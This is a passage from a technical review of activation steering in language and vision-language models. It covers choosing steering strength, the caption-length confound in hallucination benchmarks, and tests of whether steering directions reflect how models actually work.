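Methods that predict a separate shift for each input still multiply it by a strength α, as plain difference-of-means steering does. MARS sets its step size from the distance to a centroid, but most methods require finding α by trial and error. If α is too small, the shift has no effect, and if it is too large, the model stops working, sometimes in a way that can be mistaken for successful steering.

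### Running a sweep

A sweep tries the same vector at a series of strengths, on examples that played no part in computing it:

1. Divide the examples into three sets: one for computing the vector, one for choosing the strength and one for the final test.
2. Run the model on the second set at eight or ten strengths, including zero and a few negative ones, which help to tell a real effect from damage.
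3. At each strength, measure the target effect and general ability, such as accuracy on unrelated questions about images.
4. Plot the target effect against general ability, with one point per strength. Among the points that lose no more ability than a limit set in advance, choose the one with the strongest effect.
5. Run the chosen strength once on the test set and report that result.

Suppose strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 raise the target behaviour by 20, 45, 60 and 62 points and lower accuracy on other tasks by 0.2, 0.8, 1.8 and 3.2 points. If accuracy may drop by at most 2 points, the best strength is 3. Checking such a limit takes many questions. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, although comparing the steered and unsteered models question by question reduces the error in the estimated drop.

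Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why the curves often have this shape. For a simplified language model steered with a difference of means, they prove that the probability of the target concept follows an S-curve. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, grows with the square of a small α:

increase in loss ≈ ½Vα²

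V measures how unevenly the vector changes the scores of possible next words. Halving a small strength cuts the damage to about a quarter. At very large strengths, the vector outweighs the prompt, and a real transformer gives the same next-word probabilities whatever the user asked. Experiments on eleven models mostly matched these predictions, except in some cases where the output degenerated into punctuation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the strength at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

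The formula assumes that the model already predicts its training text perfectly, so any change can only make it worse, but a model that is bad at a task has room to improve. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), steering made the text-only Llama 3.2 1B more accurate on common-sense and arithmetic questions, though the gains began to shrink at the largest strength tested.

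*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) uses a simpler rule, which is to take the largest strength at which the target effect is still rising. This rule ignores side effects, so it would select 4 in the example above. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) instead rejected some of its best-scoring strengths because they did worse in side-effect checks.

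### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Suppose the steering direction has length 1 and the hidden state starts at right angles to it:

| Original length | α | New length | Turn towards the steering direction | New cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 11.2 | 27° | 0.45 |
| 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 45° | 0.71 |
| 10 | 20 | 22.4 | 63° | 0.89 |
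| 20 | 10 | 22.4 | 27° | 0.45 |

As α grows, the hidden state's angle changes less and less while its length keeps increasing. The same α also turns a long hidden state less than a short one, so if a model's image tokens have longer hidden states than its text tokens, α will steer the image tokens less.

To separate the two effects, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) studies seven text-only models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. It first trains linear classifiers to detect each concept from the hidden state. Classifiers given only the state's direction did about as well as those given the whole state, while those given only its length did little better than guessing.

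They then set the angle and the length independently:

h′ = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)u)

Here r is the hidden state's original length, s is the steering direction, and u is the direction of the hidden state's component perpendicular to s. The target cosine between the new state and s is γ, and β rescales the length. For a state of length 10 and γ = 0.7, keeping the length fixed (β = 1) gives 7.0 units along s and 7.1 along u. With β = 1.2, these become 8.4 and 8.6. Plain addition reaches the same angle with 9.8 units along s and leaves the perpendicular component at 10, for a total length of 14.

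At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while the target scores changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. This goes against earlier methods that rotate the hidden state and deliberately preserve its length. The best β may be higher than 1.2, the largest value tested. When every token received the same added vector, shrinking the results back to their original lengths made little difference. Length seems to matter mainly when the method forces every token to the same steep angle.

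Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state of fixed length has too little room for other information once the concept takes up much of it. But β enlarges the concept and everything else by the same factor, and these models normalise the hidden state before each layer, so the next layer receives almost the same vector with or without β. A longer state does reduce the relative weight of the updates that later layers add, which may be the real reason. The study covers only one depth per model and no image inputs. It still makes sense to report the cosine and the change in length alongside α, because the effect of a given α depends on the model, layer and token.

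### Why shorter captions look more accurate

Work on object hallucination, where a model mentions objects that are not in the picture, shows how a sweep can mislead. The usual benchmark, CHAIR, compares the objects in a caption with labels that people have given to the photograph. It has two scores:

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one absent object / all captions

CHAIR_I = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

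CHAIR_S depends heavily on caption length. Suppose each mention of an object has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability that a caption contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% with ten objects and 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 27% with six. A vector that only shortened captions from ten objects to six would therefore appear to remove a third of the hallucinations, even though each mention would be just as likely to be wrong.

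CHAIR_I is 5% in both cases, but caption length can affect it too. If the first six mentions are wrong 3% of the time and the last four 8% of the time, the average is 5%, and leaving out the last four lowers it to 3%. *REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length in Qwen2.5-VL-7B without steering. CHAIR_S was 14% when captions were limited to 64 tokens, 28% at 128 tokens and 31% at 512. CHAIR_I rose from 6.4% at 64 tokens to 8.2% at 128, then stayed about the same at 512. Changing the token limit can therefore affect the scores more than many steering methods do.

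### VTI and Nullu

In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) introduced Visual and Textual Intervention (VTI), which adds one set of vectors to the vision encoder and another to the language model. For the visual vectors, they hid random patches of each image, averaged the encoder's features over 50 such versions and subtracted the features of the original. For the textual vectors, they subtracted the hidden states for a caption with invented objects from those for a correct caption of the same image. They then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences across their 50 examples, rather than averaging them.

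The strengths for CHAIR were chosen to keep captions at a similar length. With LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 51.0% to 35.8% on 500 images, and the average caption length fell from 102.2 to 93.8. Recall, the share of labelled objects that the captions mention, rose from 75.2% to 76.8%.

How much of this could come from length? If the number of mentions shrinks in proportion to length and each mention is equally risky, the new rate should be

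1 − (1 − old CHAIR_S)^(new length / old length)

For VTI this gives 1 − 0.49^0.918 = 48%. Length would account for about 3 of the 15 points, so these results are reasonable evidence of a real improvement.

Nullu, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, edits weights instead of adding vectors. They also contrasted correct captions with captions containing invented objects, but kept the four main directions of difference at each layer. If the columns of V are these directions, the edit replaces a feedforward weight matrix W in the later layers with

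W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

so the matrix can no longer write along them. The edited model runs at its normal speed. With captions of at most 64 tokens, CHAIR_S fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.4% to 21.4% in MiniGPT-4. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference captions, hardly changed in the first model and rose slightly in the second.

The number of directions Nullu removes sets its strength. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S was 20.2% with two directions removed, 15.2% with four, 17.8% with eight and 17.2% with sixteen. The score for four is also the paper's main result, so Yang and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of directions using the test itself, which favours their method.

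### What else the vectors change

In *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both methods at a range of strengths and recorded CHAIR_S and caption length at each. As VTI's strength increased, hallucinations became rarer and captions shorter. To find out why, they fed the model fixed captions and measured how far the best ordinary token scored above the end-of-text token at each position. VTI reduced this margin throughout, making the model more likely to stop.

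Nullu kept captions about as long or made them slightly longer, but it made the model use common words less and rare words more. Zhang and colleagues treat this as an unwanted side effect. It may be one, but any successful method would cause some of the shift. Models often invent common objects such as chairs, cars and people, so removing those mentions reduces the use of common words.

Their own method, MESA, trains a small network to alter the image tokens so that the model's next-word probabilities resemble those for a degraded or missing image. A second training objective keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to normal. MESA then steers away from the altered state. The last column of this table applies the length formula to their results for 1,000 images:

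| LLaVA-1.5 | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Length | CHAIR_S expected from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.8% | 13.4% | 77.7% | 98.7 | – |
| VTI | 40.7% | 12.0% | 75.1% | 80.3 | 42.0% |
| Nullu | 44.8% | 13.0% | 75.1% | 97.8 | 48.5% |
| MESA | 31.0% | 8.6% | 75.8% | 93.5 | 47.0% |

By a rough calculation, caption length could explain nearly all of VTI's improvement here and hardly any of MESA's. The true effect of length may be smaller, because VTI's recall fell by less than three points while its captions shrank by 19%, so many of the lost words probably named no new objects. VTI also shortened captions more here than in Liu and colleagues' study, perhaps because the two studies used different strengths or decoding methods.

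MESA's results are good, but its explanation for them is less well supported. Zhang and colleagues say that the first objective isolates the hallucination signal while the second protects everything else. But training with only the second objective lowered CHAIR_S further (to 41.6%) than training with only the first (to 46.4%). They set the strength to 1.4 because recall dropped noticeably at 1.6. This criterion is sensible, though they appear to have applied it to the same benchmark on which they report results.

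### REVIS and the language prior

REVIS is based on the idea that hallucinations come from a language prior, the model's habit of guessing what a typical description would contain. Wu and colleagues compute two differences of means. The raw visual vector v is the hidden state for a correct caption with its image minus the state for the same caption without the image. The prior vector p is the state for a caption with invented objects minus the state for a reply such as "I don't see any image here", both without an image. They then remove from v the part that lies along p:

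v⊥ = v − (v·p / ‖p‖²) p

If v = (4, 2) and p = (1, 1), then v·p = 6 and ‖p‖² = 2. Subtracting the part of v that lies along p gives v⊥ = (4, 2) − (6/2) × (1, 1) = (1, −1), which is at right angles to p. REVIS adds v⊥ at one layer, and only at tokens whose hidden state has an unusually low cosine with v⊥. Without this cosine check, LLaVA-1.5 fell into endless repetition.

At a strength of about 0.7, the raw vector v made Qwen2.5-VL produce repetitive or empty text. Both CHAIR scores fell to zero because such text contains no false objects. The projected vector v⊥ still worked at 1.6, and Wu and colleagues conclude that removing the prior made it more stable. But projection also shortens the vector, and their formulas do not rescale it. They report that v and the prior vector p have a high cosine in deep layers. If it were 0.9, v⊥ would be only √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.44 times as long as v, and a strength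 of 1.6 would shift the representation about as far as 0.7 does with the raw vector. A fair comparison would give both vectors the same length. The prior vector may also capture more than guessing, because a detailed caption and a one-line refusal differ in many other ways.

With Qwen2.5-VL, the strengths they tried gave these results:

| α | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 8.1% | 70.2 |
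| 1.0 | 27% | 7.3% | 73.1 |
| 1.2 | 26% | 6.6% | 72.1 |
| 1.4 | 29% | 7.3% | 71.1 |
| 1.6 | 25% | 8.2% | 72.2 |
| 1.8 | 30% | 8.9% | 69.5 |
| 2.0 | 29% | 8.3% | 70.0 |

Wu and colleagues describe a curve with its best point at a strength of 1.6, which they use in their main results. However, they used only 100 images, so each percentage point of CHAIR_S is a single caption. The neighbouring strengths score 29% and 30%, so the dip at 1.6 looks like chance. A strength of 1.2 produces one more caption with an error but has a clearly lower CHAIR_I. At 1.6, fewer captions contain errors, but object mentions are no more accurate. Shorter captions would produce the same pattern, but Wu and colleagues report neither caption length nor recall, so readers cannot tell whether this is the cause.

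Other results are stronger. In LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 54% to 30%, too large a drop to be chance, although MM-Vet also fell from 35.9 to 33.5. In InternVL3.5, CHAIR_S fell from 30% to 23% and CHAIR_I from 9.1% to 5.7%, so its object mentions became more accurate. In Qwen2.5-VL, REVIS raised average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects from 88.2% to 90.0%, and caption length can't affect those answers.

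The study also found that VTI cut Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR_S from 14% to 9% in captions of at most 64 tokens, but lowered its MM-Vet score from 70.2 to 56.4. With a limit of 512 tokens, VTI raised CHAIR_S from 31% without steering to 35%.

### Checks for side effects

A lower hallucination rate is convincing only if the steered model passes the following checks at the strength that produced it.

1. Captions should stay about as long as before, both in words and in mentions of objects. If they get shorter, compare the same number of mentions from the start of each caption, steered and unsteered.
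2. They should still cover the objects that are really there. On AMBER, another captioning benchmark, VTI and MESA had similar shares of descriptions with hallucinations, 28.1% and 27.4%, compared with 36.4% without steering. But VTI reduced coverage from 50.9% to 47.6%, while MESA only reduced it to 50.4%.
3. The text should remain fluent. Count empty, truncated and repetitive captions as failures, because CHAIR treats them as free of errors. Perplexity alone can miss repetition, since a looping sentence is easy to predict.
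4. Performance on unrelated tasks should hold up. Liu and colleagues used strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 for the combined method on CHAIR but 0.9 for both vectors in their other tests, so those tests can't show what the CHAIR setting does to other abilities. With a gated method, it is also worth checking that the unrelated inputs pass the gate, and safety vectors need a test for over-refusal.
5. Few inputs should move the wrong way. A fall from 31 to 25 failed captions could mean that steering fixed six and spoiled none, or that it fixed 16 and spoiled ten. The first result would be fairly unlikely by chance (p = 0.03 in a sign test), the second quite likely (p = 0.33). *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work on text models in which some concepts responded in reverse to their own steering vector, so the count is needed for each concept too.
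6. Steering should beat a written instruction, such as "Describe this image in about 90 words and mention only what you can clearly see." The length in the instruction should match that of the steered captions. The main comparisons in the VTI, Nullu, MESA and REVIS papers are with other decoding, attention and steering methods, so it remains unclear how much of the improvement a user could get just by asking.

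## Testing whether the model uses the direction as assumed

A steering vector that changes answers without side effects is useful even if nobody knows why it works. Knowing why helps to predict what it will do to new inputs, and it matters to anyone who treats the vector as a discovery about the model. Three different claims are at stake:

1. A classifier can read the property from a hidden state's position along the direction.
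2. Moving hidden states along the direction changes the output as intended.
3. The unsteered model relies on that direction when it deals with the property.

A direction that reveals a class may not steer the model, and a direction that steers it may not reveal the class. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x and y. x is +1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones, but later layers ignore it. y is 0 for every picture, but later layers would answer "red" if it were positive and "blue" if it were negative. Projecting the hidden state onto (1, 0) gives the colour, but adding that direction doesn't change the answer. Adding or subtracting (0, 1) controls the answer, but projecting onto it gives 0 for every picture. The direction (1, 1) works for both purposes, yet the unsteered model doesn't use it and can't name the colour, because y is always 0. This can happen in practice. *Steerable but Not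 Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering acted through "dormant pathways", away from where the information seemed to be.

Most of the evidence on steering concerns the first two claims. Braun and colleagues linked the two by finding that better-separated datasets are easier to steer, and the transfer of text vectors to generated images supports the second. Neither result shows whether the third claim is true.

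### Swapping one colour for another

The strongest support from multimodal models comes from Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They generated pictures of a single coloured shape in many positions and averaged the relevant image tokens for each of six colours. From each average they subtracted the overall mean, then scaled the result to length 1. To turn colour A into colour B, they changed every image token h as it entered the language model:

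h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

When red is swapped for blue, a token with a projection of 3 on "red" loses 3 units of red and gains 3 units of blue. The projection sets the size of the change, so there is no steering strength to tune. The swap was tested on 60 photographs, ten per colour, by steering each towards the five other colours and asking the model what colour the object was.

They also built vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape, and used them to try to make the model report, say, a red square as a blue triangle in a picture of several objects. This counted as a success only if the model reported the new object, stopped reporting the old one and still reported a third object correctly. The comparison vectors came from linear probes. The "simplified" version keeps only the ten main directions among the 36 probe vectors. All figures are success rates.

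| Test and source of the vectors | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL2.5 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour in photographs, class means | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |
| Colour in photographs, probes | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| Colour in photographs, simplified probes | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Colour and shape, class means | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |
| Colour and shape, probes | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Colour and shape, simplified probes | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |

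This is good evidence for the second claim, because a vector that merely disturbed the model would rarely make it name the colour the researchers had chosen from five. The vectors also worked on photographs with shadows and varied shades, even though they came from flat artificial colours.

Savietto and colleagues conclude that the probes learned shortcuts that separate the training pictures but that the model itself doesn't use. They may be right, but their formula could also explain some of the gap. The size of the change depends on h·v_A, so the formula barely changes hidden states along a direction where their values are small. For h = (10, 1), it removes 10 units along (1, 0) and only 1 unit along (0, 1). Making changes of the same size with both kinds of vector would show how much of the gap this explains.

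Their evidence on the third claim is indirect, because it comes from the models' behaviour without steering. The 36 vectors form an orderly map, in which pairs that share a colour or a shape are more similar than pairs that share neither. Vectors for 100 hues form a closed loop, with the greens crowded together. When the models had to pick the colour most similar to a target, their confidence correlated at 0.78 to 0.84 with how far the chosen colour's vector stood out from the alternatives, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for distance on the colour wheel. So the map reflects something about the models' processing that the colour wheel doesn't. But both measures predicted the chosen colour about equally well, correctly in 67% to 75% of cases.

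In another test, the models had to find a particular coloured shape among up to 39 others. Accuracy fell as the most similar distractor's vector came closer to the target's, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.97. Savietto and colleagues calculated these correlations over groups of trials, which usually makes them look stronger. Objects with similar vectors also look alike, so visual similarity may explain the drop in accuracy. I therefore give more weight to the confidence result.

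### Probe directions in traffic scenes

Probe weights did steer the models in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, a study of small driving models. The researchers used a driving simulator to make sets of pictures that differ in only one respect, such as the presence of a pedestrian, the number of traffic barrels, the side of the road someone is walking on or the direction a bicycle is facing. They trained linear classifiers at every layer of six models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and tested the classifiers on a simulated town not used in training. The classifiers detected nearby pedestrians almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying which way a pedestrian was facing.

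The researchers then added or subtracted the classifier weights while the models described a picture. In one example, Ovis2.5 stopped mentioning a pedestrian but still described the red barn and the cornfields. In another, Qwen3-VL described two people instead of one. Steering had the expected effect except for orientation. Unlike Savietto and colleagues, these researchers set the steering strength separately, which may be why their probes worked.

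They take the otherwise accurate descriptions as evidence that models store these concepts at right angles to one another. The examples fit this only roughly, because the stop sign in the pedestrian's picture was also described as a yield sign. The examples that turned a left blinker into a right one are harder to interpret. In those, they also applied the vector to the last token, which may have changed the choice between "left" and "right" without changing how the model processed the picture.

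Most classifiers trained on simulated pictures to detect the presence and number of pedestrians also worked on real street photographs, so they had not just learned quirks of the simulator. In some cases, a classifier could read the property even though the model answered the question wrongly. In these cases, which the paper calls "cognitive failure", the first claim holds without the third.

### One vector for four tasks

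The main challenges come from experiments on text-only models. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths, and only for that task. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

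Simple non-linear units are enough to produce the second result. Suppose a later layer computes three outputs from two coordinates:

A = max(0, x − y), B = max(0, y − x), C = max(0, x + y − 1)

Starting from (0, 0), adding (1, 0) switches on only A, and adding (0, 1) switches on only B. Adding both gives (1, 1), where A and B are 0 and C is 1. The effect can also depend on the strength of the push. Starting from x = 0, a unit such as max(0, x − 2) stays at 0 after a push of 1 but rises to 1 after a push of 3.

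Hewitt's experiments refute the general rules that more of a direction always means more of the same concept and that the sum of two directions always means both concepts. They don't show how often these rules fail for vectors that researchers compute from data. They also don't contradict the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some features are directions. Hewitt accepts this but considers the weak version too little to rely on for interpretability or safety.

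Hewitt disputes the obvious objection that gradient descent finds unnatural vectors, from which we can learn little about differences of means. Hewitt sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural, and invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness formally. Averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) is sometimes cited in favour of differences of means. According to Nadaf, however, it compares them with principal components and classifier weights, so its results don't contradict Hewitt's claim about trained vectors.

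Hewitt also discusses an argument by Africa (2026) that differences of means should work, partly because they are natural in some sense. The example with x and y suggests one way to make this precise. There the difference of means is (2, 0), with no component along y, because y has the same average for both colours. Gradient descent would instead move directly along y. Sampling error aside, a difference of means therefore can't use a coordinate that ordinary inputs never change. This is an advantage for interpretation, even if trained vectors steer better.

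However, the advantage is limited because confounds and excessive steering strengths remain a problem. Repeating Hewitt's experiments using differences of means, and measuring all four tasks at every strength, would show whether the problem also affects differences of means.

### Many vectors for one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, approach the problem from the other side, arguing that a vector's effect can't reveal which vector the model uses. For small pushes, the change in the model's output scores is approximately αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to small changes in the hidden state. If Jv₀ = 0, then

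J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect. With J = (1, 0), for example, both (1, 0) and (1, 5) raise the score by 1.

The proof applies to one prompt at a time, because J differs between prompts. If a second prompt has J = (0, 1), the same two vectors change the score by 0 and 5. Two different vectors are equivalent for all prompts only if J sends their difference to zero for every prompt, and the proof doesn't show that such a pair exists.

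Their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B and five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of prompts, then added a random vector of length 1 at right angles to v. They steered the models with and without this addition on 100 new prompts. Trait scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. In a larger test with 50 random directions per trait, the average difference was 0.24 to 0.29 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

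The test shows that most random additions to v have little effect. It doesn't show that the model could do without v, because we would expect the same result if v were the model's own direction. The altered vector still contains all of v, and the addition may be small in comparison. For example, if v is 5 units long, adding 1 unit at right angles turns it by only 11°.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared steering with the difference of means and steering with the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. Similar scores could mean that neither vector had much effect, so both should also be compared with the unsteered model. If both did have an effect, they may share a useful component. Two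 vectors of length 1 with cosine c each have a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with the direction halfway between them, which is 0.48 even for c = −0.54.

The same reasoning applies to an earlier result that Nadaf cites, in which more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors all induced the same behaviour. If each vector had a cosine of 0.3 with a single shared direction and they were otherwise unrelated, any two of them would have a cosine of 0.3² = 0.09 and so be nearly orthogonal. If they were exactly orthogonal, at most 11 could have a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, so whether all 800 could share a direction in this way depends on how close to orthogonal they are.

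These results undermine the inference from "this vector makes the model polite" to "this vector is the model's representation of politeness". The model may still have such a representation, and whichever vector works can still be used for steering.

Shukla reaches a similar conclusion using a different method in *Behavior Is Not Representation*. Shukla broke down Gemma 2 2B steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This may be partly because the autoencoder is trained on ordinary hidden states and can only add features, whereas a steering vector is a difference between hidden states and may need to subtract some.

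### Steering without a readable answer

Contrary to Nadaf's expectation, steering sometimes brought out an answer that the model did not already hold in readable form. The study steered with function vectors. Each is the mean hidden state for prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the mean for prompts without them. The study covered 12 tasks, including forming plurals and naming capital cities, and six text models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To check whether an answer was readable before steering, Nadaf applied each model's output matrix to its unsteered hidden states, a technique known as the logit lens, which Billa also used.

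In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering produced the right answer more than 10% of the time, but the answer wasn't among the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens that often at any layer. In only three combinations, the answer was readable but steering couldn't produce it. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, whereas answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf applied the output matrix to the vectors, even those with more than 90% accuracy gave high scores to an incoherent set of words.

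A plausible explanation is that a function vector acts like an instruction. A vector for "give the plural" doesn't have to contain the word "dogs", and the model may not have computed that word when the vector is added. The lens can also miss information that is there. A small non-linear network could decode the answer in five of the ten cases, but none of the decoders Nadaf tried could do so in the other five.

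The scoring may explain some of the rest. For most tasks, steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens test counted only the correct next token. A model that wrote "the" before the answer would pass the first test and fail the second.

The study therefore gives a good reason not to rule out a concept just because the logit lens can't find it, as Billa's threshold would. It is consistent with the idea that adding a direction can carry out a task, and if anything extends that idea to directions that represent what to do with an input.

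### Controls for causal use

Random vectors of the same length are the usual control, but v may easily outperform them. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, most random directions had little effect on the trait. A difference of means for an unrelated concept, scaled to the same length, is a harder test because it resembles real variation in the hidden states. To test whether one direction u within v is responsible for the steering effect, a researcher can subtract the part of v along u and scale the remainder back to the original length. If the remainder steers just as well, u was not needed.

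Removal tests the third claim more directly than addition does, because it asks what the model loses. Setting the component along v to zero can create an unusual state if its normal value is far from zero. A better choice is to move every input to the same typical value, such as that of the midpoint m between the two centroids:

h′ = h − [(h − m)·v / ‖v‖²] v

If red objects have a projection of 8 and blue ones of 6, every state ends up at 7 and the direction no longer distinguishes them. A model that relies on the direction should get worse at naming colours but not shapes. If it doesn't get worse at naming colours, it may not use the direction, or it may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. But a change in the answers doesn't prove that the model used the direction before the edit. In the example with x and y, removing (1, 1) from a red object's state (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5),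 and the model outputs "blue" even though it had never used that direction.

A sweep over strengths should measure several unrelated concepts along with the target. Hewitt's four-task vector would look like an ordinary steering vector if tested on only one task at one strength. Ideally, the sweep would show the pattern Gan and colleagues saw, in which a yellow-orange picture became orange and then red.

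Sums need a similar test. Let s be the difference in logits between the target answer and the alternative. If two vectors combine by addition, then

s(v₁ + v₂) ≈ s(v₁) + s(v₂) − s(0)

If the vectors' effects add, and s(0) = −1, s(v₁) = 2 and s(v₂) = 0, then s(v₁ + v₂) should be about 3. Logits are better than probabilities for this test because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. For images, a researcher could add a red-to-blue vector and a square-to-triangle vector, then check whether a red square becomes a blue triangle while the other objects stay the same.

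Finally, the vector has to work on prompts unlike those that produced it. Nadaf's best function vectors lost less than 10 percentage points of accuracy on differently worded prompts in Llama 3.1 8B, though the vector for translating English into Spanish lost 17.6 points. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reported less encouraging results for behaviours and called for more work before anyone relies on steering vectors to generalise. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes that the same vector works on one input and fails on another because inputs lie at different positions around the steering axis, and only some positions are sensitive to steering.

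This test is mildest when only the wording of the prompt changes, and stricter when the task changes too. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four text models at the same strength while the models either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a task that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour in the task. An equivalent test for a multimodal model would compute a vector from questions about colour, then apply it during a task that depends on colour without mentioning it, such as picking the ripe tomato.
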